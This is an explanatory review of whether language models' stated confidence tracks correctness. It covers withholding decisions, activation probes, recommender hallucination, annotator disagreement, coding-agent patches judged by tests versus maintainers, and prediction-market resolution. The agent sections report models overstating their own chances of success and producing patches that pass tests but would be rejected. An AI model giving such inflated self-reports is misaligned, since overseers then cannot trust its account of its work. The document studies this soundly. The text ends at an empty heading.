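A positive gap means the number predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. When Gemma 4 answered SimpleQA questions, for example, its rating on the labelled scale had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness, barely better than chance, but 0.80 for whether the model later stood by its answer. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 for correctness and 0.62 for the later decision.

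| Model and questions | Gap, labelled scale | Gap, 0–100 number | Gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
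| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

On the labelled scale, the gap was always positive, ranging from +0.05 to +0.26. For token probabilities, it was within 0.06 of zero in six of eight cases. The 0–100 number was less consistent, partly because Gemma 4 gave "100" for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

The cautious instructions might have produced the result, so Kumaran repeated the second phase without them. GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the gaps for verbal confidence remained.

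They also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and a reasoning version of Qwen 3. These models answered two further sets of questions. One contained hard questions from SuperGPQA, and the other was Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge with free-text answers. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

### Could the decision be a simple cut-off?

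A positive gap doesn't prove that verbal confidence is about anything other than correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer that it rates below 60%. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the same ratings predict correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.7, the gap is 0.3, which is bigger than any gap in the table even though the ratings are only estimates of correctness.

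To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from each verbal rating the part that token probability could account for. If V is the rating and L the calibrated token probability, the analysis fits a straight line,

V = a + bL + e,

and keeps the remainder e. In these models, token probability was the best available guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, e would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision.

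The variable e still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 on the labelled scale, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance level. In several cases, a higher e went with more wrong answers. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that verbal confidence couldn't account for predicted both correctness (median 0.69) and the decision (median 0.63).

However, the argument against the cut-off explanation is incomplete. If a model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate that it reports, it will also stand by an answer that it happens to rate too highly, so e will predict the decision even without any separate readiness to commit. The analysis establishes that part of verbal confidence is unrelated to correctness and correlates with the later decision, but it can't show whether that part is a readiness to commit or an error in estimating correctness.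 In either case, it doesn't help a user judge whether the answer is right.

This part also varied greatly in size. After the adjustment, the labelled rating on SimpleQA kept about 90% of its power to predict Gemma 4's decisions, but only 17% of its power to predict GPT-4o's. The adjustment is less reliable for the reasoning models because their token probabilities predict correctness poorly. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven cases where both were available.

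### Signs of the decision inside the model

In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Kumaran could also examine activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Kumaran recorded them just after the model answered, before it was asked about withholding the answer. A simple classifier trained on Gemma 4's activations predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. For activations recorded at the end of the question, before the model had an answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The results for Gemma 3 were similar.

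The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising. One would expect activations to contain more information about the model's decision than about correctness, because the model computes the decision itself from the question and the answer, while correctness depends on facts the model may lack. The more telling result is that the direction in the activations that best predicted the decision was almost exactly at right angles to the one that best predicted correctness, so the two signals were largely separate.

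Kumaran then tested whether shifting the activations would change the decision. The shift was along the difference between the activations for answers with high and low verbal confidence, after removing whatever that difference shared with token probability. Shifting Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence made it withhold more answers. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already withheld few. So a signal specific to verbal confidence can affect the decision, although the shift was applied right at the moment of decision and need not reflect what normally happens. The test was impractical in Gemma 3 because the directions for verbal confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

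Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than chance in most cases, though most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. The safest interpretation is therefore that a model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is right, and often more about whether the model will keep that answer.

### Confidence when mistakes are costly

If verbal confidence guided decisions sensibly, a model would withhold more answers when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and withholding earned nothing. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

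c · 1 − (1 − c) · λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

Whatever the penalty, the ten models almost never withheld an answer, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions to answer or withhold matched the rule for their stated confidence only 12 to 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

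Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This reduced the losses of all ten models, which they take as evidence that the stated confidence is often useful. But every model's average score was still below zero, so each would have done better by withholding every answer. The stated confidence was too high to rely on safely when mistakes were penalized so heavily.

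These results seem hard to reconcile with Kumaran's, in which models withheld up to 83% of their answers. The two studies used mostly different models and questions, but they also gave different instructions. Kumaran's prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", while Wang and colleagues gave a numerical penalty. Models may respond more to words of caution than to the size of a penalty. If so, verbal confidence could help predict which answers a model will withhold under a given prompt, but not how much risk the model will take.

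### The same answer from someone else

Language models' confidence in an answer depends on who is credited with it, even though that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They inserted each of the four options either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They later repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

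| How the model gave its confidence | Average increase for its "own" answer, six open models | Increase for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied between models. When the models gave percentages, the effect was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 model. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, should produce the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that the models treat having produced an answer as a reason to trust it.

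That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, because its choices are right more often than options picked at random. In this experiment, however, three of the four options were wrong, and the model had not chosen any of them. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much harm the effect does in normal use. The wording also differed slightly, since one version said "your answer" and the other said "the answer". But the effect persisted on open-ended versions of the same questions, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

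Each MMLU question has exactly one correct option, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this made the numbers more accurate with all three methods, but the totals were still too far above 100% for the numbers to be read as probabilities.

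### Confidence in toys that don't exist

Language models that recommend products for shops and streaming services sometimes suggest items that the company doesn't stock or that don't exist. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of about 300 users per catalogue, the models received the user's 30 most recent choices but not the catalogue itself. Each model then recommended ten items and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

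| Catalogue | Entries | Recommended items that were in it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 62,423 | 97.3–99.4% | Too low for all four models |
| Yelp businesses | 150,346 | 61.3–88.4% | Too low for three, too high for one |
| Amazon toys and games | 890,874 | 39.0–50.7% | Too high for all four models |

Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of items in the catalogue ran from 39.0% to 99.4%. Each model had its own usual level, about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral, and kept close to it everywhere. Whether a model looked too cautious or too confident therefore depended mainly on the catalogue. (Deciding whether two titles name the same toy is itself a matter of judgment. Another language model did it here, and its overall rates were close to those from 201 human decisions.)

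Across the settings Ravikumar tried, removing the recommendations with the lowest confidence reduced the share of items outside the catalogue by only 1.65 percentage points at most, and sometimes raised it. A simple correction for overconfidence would not fix this, because lowering every score doesn't separate real items from invented ones if the scores don't already distinguish them.

Ravikumar's explanation is that the models were rating how well an item suited the user's taste, not whether it was in the catalogue. If so, the numbers might be accurate as ratings of taste. To test this, Ravikumar used a prompt that referred explicitly to the Yelp catalogue. Llama's average confidence rose from 75 to 86 and Claude's fell from 67 to 53, although both recommended more businesses that were in the catalogue. The wording affects the number, but the new prompt also changed the recommendations,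 so the test can't isolate what the number measures.

The audit didn't compare the ratings with what users liked, which would directly test the taste explanation. A simpler possibility is that each model outputs a habitual figure for most recommendations, whatever the question. The near-constant levels fit that explanation at least as well. The audit shows convincingly that the confidence did not track whether an item was in the catalogue, but it doesn't establish what the confidence did track.

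### How overconfident are the models?

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On easy sets, such as school science questions, nearly all the models were underconfident.

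Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. If a model gave 75% for everything, it would be 20 points underconfident on a test where it got 95% right and 25 points overconfident where it got 50% right. The recommender audit's results are close to this extreme. An average such as nine points of overconfidence therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

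Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could compare each stated confidence with the true probability, taken from American life tables, rather than with a single right or wrong answer. The models' confidence that their guesses were within 1 year averaged 34.2%, while the true probability averaged 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability averaged 92.0%.

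Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, close to the true average of 54.2%, while the other models' average confidence was 66.5% and the true average was 52.8%. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. This suggests that stated confidence can closely follow a well-defined target, at least when statistics determine the answer and the models may have seen similar tables in training.

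On very hard questions, even reasoning models still state confidence levels far from their accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, average stated confidence ranged from 51% for GPT-5-nano to 94% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 47 points for every model, and 50 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Large gaps are expected on such a difficult test because of the hard-easy effect, so these results are little evidence of how large the gaps are on everyday questions.

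Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may not apply to newer ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how the stated probabilities of more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, change with new information. A typical item might describe wet ground and people with umbrellas, ask how likely it is that it has rained, and then mention a water-splashing festival nearby. The probabilities moved in the right direction on average in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the change was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the new fact with "Someone said that" than when it presented the fact as something the model had learned.

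Changing how the model reported its answer, without giving it new information, also changed the numbers. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The items have no known correct probabilities, so the study can't show which way of asking is more accurate.

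## Correct according to whom?

To measure how often a language model's answers are right, researchers need a way to mark them. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the usual methods are matching factual answers exactly against an answer key, running software tests on code, and verifying the final answer in mathematics. Other researchers take a vote among human annotators or have a second language model grade the answers. Whichever method they use, a calibrated confidence number matches how often answers given that confidence are marked correct by that method.

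Graders can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. An exact-match key that lists "Volga" rejects "the Volga River". A grading model might accept 80 of 100 answers, of which eight are wrong, and reject 20, of which three are right. In that case 75 answers are right, so a confidence of 80% on each answer is calibrated to the grader's verdicts but five points too high as the probability that an answer is right.

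Some questions have no agreed answer to check the judge against. Suppose 60% of a large population of annotators would call a certain comment toxic. The chance of a "toxic" verdict then depends on who gives it.

| Who decides | Chance of the verdict "toxic" |
|---|---|
| One annotator chosen at random | 60% |
| Majority of 3 random annotators | 65% |
| Majority of 5 | 68% |
| Majority of 101 | 98% |
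| One particular reader | Anything from 0 to 100% |

If 60% of people would find a comment toxic, the probability that most of three randomly chosen annotators call it toxic is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With a larger panel, a majority verdict of "toxic" becomes nearly certain, although people disagree about the comment as much as before. A moderator who sees "98% toxic" could easily assume that almost everyone would find the comment toxic, when two people in five would not. The 60% doesn't determine what a particular reader would think either, just as the risk for a group of patients doesn't determine the risk for any one patient.

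### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each pair of sentences. They imagined an ideal classifier whose probabilities exactly match the vote shares, and scored it in the usual way, against the majority's choice. Its top answer always agreed with the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only 75%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence, was therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, scored better, with an error of 0.14.

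Baan and colleagues then corrected RoBERTa with temperature scaling, the adjustment by a constant T that Kumaran used for token probabilities. Its calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. They concluded that researchers should compare each prediction with the full set of votes. ChaosNLI's creators deliberately chose sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators, so the problem should be smaller on most data.

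The ideal classifier's bad result doesn't mean that the usual test is broken. Anyone who knows that 60 of 100 people chose a label should be certain that the majority chose it. The classifier gave 60% because it was predicting the share of votes. Baan, Fernández and colleagues draw this distinction themselves in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), which shows that researchers use the same number both for the chance that a model is right and for the share of people who would choose a label. If a model gives every label the same probability, a user can't tell whether people are divided or the model is unreliable. The paper recommends using the probabilities for the share of people and training a separate component to predict the model's errors.

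A short calculation shows why the choice of label matters in training. Let π be the share of annotators who would say "toxic", q the model's stated probability and A the answer of one random annotator, coded 1 for "toxic" and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is

E[(q − A)²] = (q − π)² + π(1 − π),

which is smallest when q = π. If the label comes from a large panel's majority and π is clearly above one half, the label is practically always 1. The error is then (q − 1)², which is smallest when q = 1. A model trained on majority votes therefore learns to give nearly 100% to a comment that 60% of people would call toxic.

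Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed this with simulated data in which one group of cases split annotators 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the calibration error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. They propose fitting the correction to individual annotators' answers instead. For temperature scaling, one randomly chosen answer per case worked as well as the full set of votes, as expected from the formula, since random answers average out to π. Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, a more flexible correction fitted to all the votes reduced the error against a random annotator by 55 to 87% across four datasets, two of which used simulated disagreement.

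The benefit can be much smaller. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared ways of matching annotators' votes on the severity of cyberbullying. On one measure of distance from the votes, a correction fitted to majority labels scored 0.237 and one fitted to the votes scored 0.233. Also retraining the model on the votes lowered the distance to 0.228.

### When a rating is close enough

Social scientists use language models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness or hate speech. A model's rating on a scale from 0 to 100 rarely matches a human rating exactly, so researchers have to decide how close it must be to count as correct. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested eight models on 14 such qualities from nine datasets. Each model rated a text and gave the probability that its rating was within a set tolerance,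 such as 10 points, of the "true value", which was a human rating. If people rated a text's politeness at 62, a model's rating of 70 would be correct with a tolerance of 10 points and wrong with a tolerance of 5.

The average calibration error of the stated confidence ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5-nano to 0.54 for Ministral-8B. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts was closest to the human raters' ranking, yet its calibration error was 0.47.

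Errors of this size can distort research that relies on confidence to select data. The researchers had GPT-5-nano rate sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee by how strongly they favoured tighter monetary policy. They then estimated how closely the committee's stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086 and the model's ratings gave 0.048. Keeping only sentences with a confidence above 90, which should have removed errors, reduced the slope to 0.026. Part of that drop may reflect the change in which sentences were counted, since the human figure used all of them.

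To correct the confidence, the researchers trained BERT, a smaller language model, on GPT-5-nano's ratings. When GPT-5-nano gave a rating with 80% confidence, BERT learned to assign 80% to that part of the scale and divide the other 20% among the rest. The researchers also used 1,000 human-rated texts per dataset to try Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to the observed share of correct ratings.

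| GPT-5-nano's confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| After training BERT on it | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.161 |

The researchers favour BERT, although Platt scaling did better on both measures in their own results. BERT's Brier score was almost the same as the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time. The researchers warn that Platt scaling often gives nearly every rating the same confidence, close to the overall share of correct ratings, which makes it useless for picking out the good ratings. BERT's advantage is that it needs no human ratings, but this also means that nothing in its training connects its confidence to what human raters would say. A project that can afford human ratings would get more accurate probabilities from Platt scaling, but they would be a poor basis for choosing which texts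 to keep.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Coding agents are language models that edit software over many steps, and researchers usually judge their work by running tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes real problems from open-source projects and counts a patch (a proposed code change) as successful if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch, also care about things the tests don't check.

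In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

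In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, some for poor code quality and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do, and the newest model tested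 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current agents.

Tests can also be wrong about whether the code works. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 incorrect patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Its 493 additional tests caught 264 of them. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can also be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. But when METR had maintainers look at some patches that had failed, it found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

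Suppose an agent gives each of 100 patches a 70% chance of success, and 70 pass the tests. Its confidence is calibrated if success means passing the tests. But if maintainers would merge half of the patches that pass and none of the others, only 35 of the 100 would be merged.

### Agents predicting their own success

Studies that ask agents to predict their own success have mostly used the benchmark's tests to decide whether the agent succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did so for short Python tasks and for SWE-bench Verified. On the Python tasks, every model overestimated its success rate. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In another experiment, the models received a series of tasks, half of which they could solve, and learned the result of each one they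 accepted. They still predicted success more than half the time.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review patches that the same underlying model had written for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
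| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing agents estimated whether each patch was correct, but they couldn't run the tests used to judge it. Some of the gap could therefore come from valid patches that the tests rejected. But the tests would have to be wrong about a large share of patches to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points, and maintainers might well have accepted even fewer patches than the tests did.

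Telling the agents to look for bugs first reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches, so the model was no better at telling them apart. An ordinary statistical correction reduced the model's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that models also overestimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting them. The overestimates ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on one benchmark, and from 15 to 41 on a harder one.

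In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web for answers, using a language model to judge each final answer against an answer key. The agents' confidence at the last step predicted these judgments well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through a search the figure was no higher than 0.60. The agents often switched from one line of search to another. Li and colleagues suggest that confidence before a switch reflects how promising the current line looks, so it does little to predict whether an answer reached through a later line will be correct.

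Developers can also choose which verdict an agent's confidence is trained to predict. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Many different actions can be reasonable at a given step, so Hathidara chose final success as the target instead of the correctness of each action. The simulated environment recorded whether the agent succeeded, and the reward for the stated confidence was 1 minus its Brier score against that record. On simulated household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. The agent remained worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

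### The case for a fixed judge

Researchers can quickly run a set of tests on thousands of patches without paying reviewers. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses coding tasks because tests give "objective, deterministic ground-truth verification" and avoid the errors of model graders. Human verdicts are less stable. For example, the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. If the judges changed between studies, nobody could tell whether a new model's confidence had become more accurate or the judges had become more lenient. METR accepts that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

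That argument supports using the same tests for every model, but the comparison can still mislead if some models do worse on what the tests don't measure. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality, so two models with the same pass rate and equally calibrated confidence could differ in how many of their patches maintainers would merge.

The gap between how often patches pass tests and how often maintainers accept them may also change over time, especially if developers train agents to pass tests. In METR's 2026 study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence of a growing gap, because the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released. A software team that relies on an agent's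 confidence could keep using tests to compare models. It could also have its own maintainers review a random sample of patches at each confidence level, to estimate how often they accept patches the agent rates at, say, 70%.

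## What event does an AI forecaster's probability refer to?

Forecasting platforms try to define what will count as each outcome by publishing rules for a question before anyone makes a forecast. AI systems now answer these questions about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and researchers can check them on thousands of settled questions by comparing each probability with how the question settled under its rules. That result can differ from what someone who read only the question's title would say had happened.

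### From question to price

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025), in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give an example from Metaculus, a forecasting site: would the CDC, the US public health agency, report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the country before 1 January 2026? Besides a title like this one, a platform publishes resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, which might state whether a probable case counts. The question has a deadline, a source (here the CDC's reports) and a resolver, the person or organisation that applies the rules. If 12,000 people had caught the virus by the deadline but the CDC had reported only 9,000 cases, the question would have settled no.

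A forecasting question's resolution rules specify the event, the deadline and who decides the outcome. They usually set no conditions, so the forecast allows for whatever governments and everyone else might do before the deadline. The population of cases that the probability refers to is less obvious, because a particular election or war happens only once. A calibration check therefore has to group different questions that received the same probability.

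Prediction markets let people trade contracts on whether an event will occur. According to Steptoe, a law firm that advises on such contracts, a "yes" contract usually pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, and traders deal with one another rather than with a bookmaker. A trader who thinks there is a 70% chance of being paid expects 70 cents on average, so a price of 60 cents looks like a bargain. Such buyers push the price up, and sellers who disagree push it down. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as the market's probability, so they read 60 cents as a 60% chance.

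A market price is only approximately a probability. If savings earn 4% a year, a trader who is certain that a contract will pay $1 in two years should offer only about 92 cents for it. Traders with more money also move the price more. Even a perfect market would give the probability that the resolver settles the contract as yes, because that is when traders are paid.

### Two rulings on one halftime show

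In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed the lyrics in the background of Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, without a microphone. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two main American prediction market platforms, had bet on whether she would perform. Kalshi's market on the show's performers had drawn more than $47.3 million in trading, and a similar one on Polymarket more than $10 million.

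Polymarket settled its contract as "yes" because her live presence on stage counted as a performance under its rules. Kalshi's rulebook excluded anyone who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, and it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used its discretion to freeze trading and settle at the last traded price, paying holders 26 cents for each "yes" contract and 74 cents for each "no".

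Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes this as essentially giving refunds. That description is loose, because Kalshi paid traders the same amount whatever they had paid. A trader who had bought "yes" at 10 cents gained 16 cents, while one who had bought it at 60 cents lost 34. One trader who had backed "yes" complained to the federal regulator and sought about $3,700.

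An AI system that had given a 90% chance that Cardi B would perform would have scored well on Polymarket. On Kalshi, its forecast would have had no yes-or-no answer to match. The possibility of such a settlement also changes what a price means. Suppose traders know that Kalshi may settle a contract at its last traded price x, and that x will not move before then. The expected payment is

x = P(yes) + x · P(last-price settlement),

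so

x = P(yes) / [1 − P(last-price settlement)].

If the chances are 20% for yes, 50% for no and 30% for a settlement at the last price, the price is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29 cents. This is the chance of a yes among the cases that Kalshi settles as yes or no, and it is about nine points higher than the overall chance of a yes.

### What counts as permanent peace

A larger dispute followed in June over Polymarket contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by various dates. According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, an agreement had to state explicitly that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and a temporary agreement did not qualify. The two countries announced an agreement over the weekend of 13–14 June, and traders immediately disagreed about whether it qualified.

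Those who wanted a yes pointed to public statements that described the deal as permanent. *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, an article by 杨 for a Chinese financial news site, reports that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had called it an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Their opponents replied that nobody had signed a final document and negotiations were continuing. The agreement also reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days.

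Polymarket leaves such disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who debate the case and then vote, with one vote per token. Chepkova cites Bloomberg's finding that nine digital wallets held more than half of the tokens used in these votes. Trading stayed open during the dispute. Someone who bought "yes" that week already knew about the announcement and was betting on how the token holders would interpret it.

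The markets settled on yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) puts the total bets at almost $480 million and gives the losing traders' objections. The ceasefire memorandum committed the US and Iran to negotiate for 60 days towards a final agreement, which suggests that the memorandum was not final. The official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline for one of the main markets. By one losing trader's calculation, the seven largest voters controlled more than half of the votes in a dispute with 565 participants. At least three wallets had bet on yes and then voted for yes, which the voting system allows. The losing traders have a financial reason to criticise the vote, but their point about the memorandum is serious because the rule excluded temporary deals.

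Anyone who used the price to judge the prospects for peace had a different problem. Write R for a yes settlement and E for the event that the reader has in mind. The formula for the error of a proxy gives

P(R) = P(E) + P(R and not E) − P(E and not R).

Here is an invented set of probabilities for a contract like this one, where E is a peace that lasts.

| | Contract settles yes | Contract settles no | Total |
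|---|---|---|---|
| Peace lasts | 28% | 2% | 30% |
| Peace does not last | 15% | 55% | 70% |
| Total | 43% | 57% | 100% |

The price should be 43 cents, since 30 + 15 − 2 = 43. If 43% of such contracts settle yes, the market is perfectly calibrated, but its price is still 13 points above the chance of lasting peace. Some of this gap was unavoidable because nobody can observe within a few weeks whether a peace is permanent, so the contract had to rely on the wording of an agreement. A looser rule would have made the 15% larger, and a stricter one would have made the 2% larger.

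The gap also affects how researchers score a forecaster. In this example, most readers would care about the chance of lasting peace. A system that correctly puts that chance at 30% will still have a worse Brier score on the contract than one that puts the chance of a yes settlement at 43%. The average difference is 0.13², or about 0.017.

### Questions that a program can write and settle

Researchers who test AI forecasters need hundreds of questions at a time and can't debate each one. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions", taken from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting platforms. The rest are "dataset questions", which a program generates by filling in templates with figures from public data.

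The templates prevent most arguments about wording. One question from September 2025 was whether there would be more "Riots" in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days. The question specifies both periods and its source, a database of political violence called ACLED, so a program can look up the answer. But this also narrows the event being forecast. A wave of unrest that ACLED's staff classified as peaceful protest would not count, and neither would a riot that was never recorded in the database. Another template question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record "according to Wikipedia", so Wikipedia determines the answer.

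People's careful wording has a similar effect. One market question asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025. If the fighting had killed 300 civilians but no uniformed personnel, the answer would have been no. Someone who saw only "India–Pakistan conflict: 5%" on a dashboard could easily take it as reassurance about a broader event.

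Templates work only where a regular data series exists. For more complicated subjects, someone has to write the rules, and language models have not been reliable at this. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, describes trial runs in which AI systems wrote ambiguous resolution criteria, relied on data that nobody collects and missed the political context of a question. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, including help with choosing questions, and it gives no error rates, but the faults it lists are still useful to look for. A program can check whether a named data series exists, but unusual cases, such as a singer who appears on stage without a microphone, are harder to anticipate.

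### How accurate AI forecasters have become

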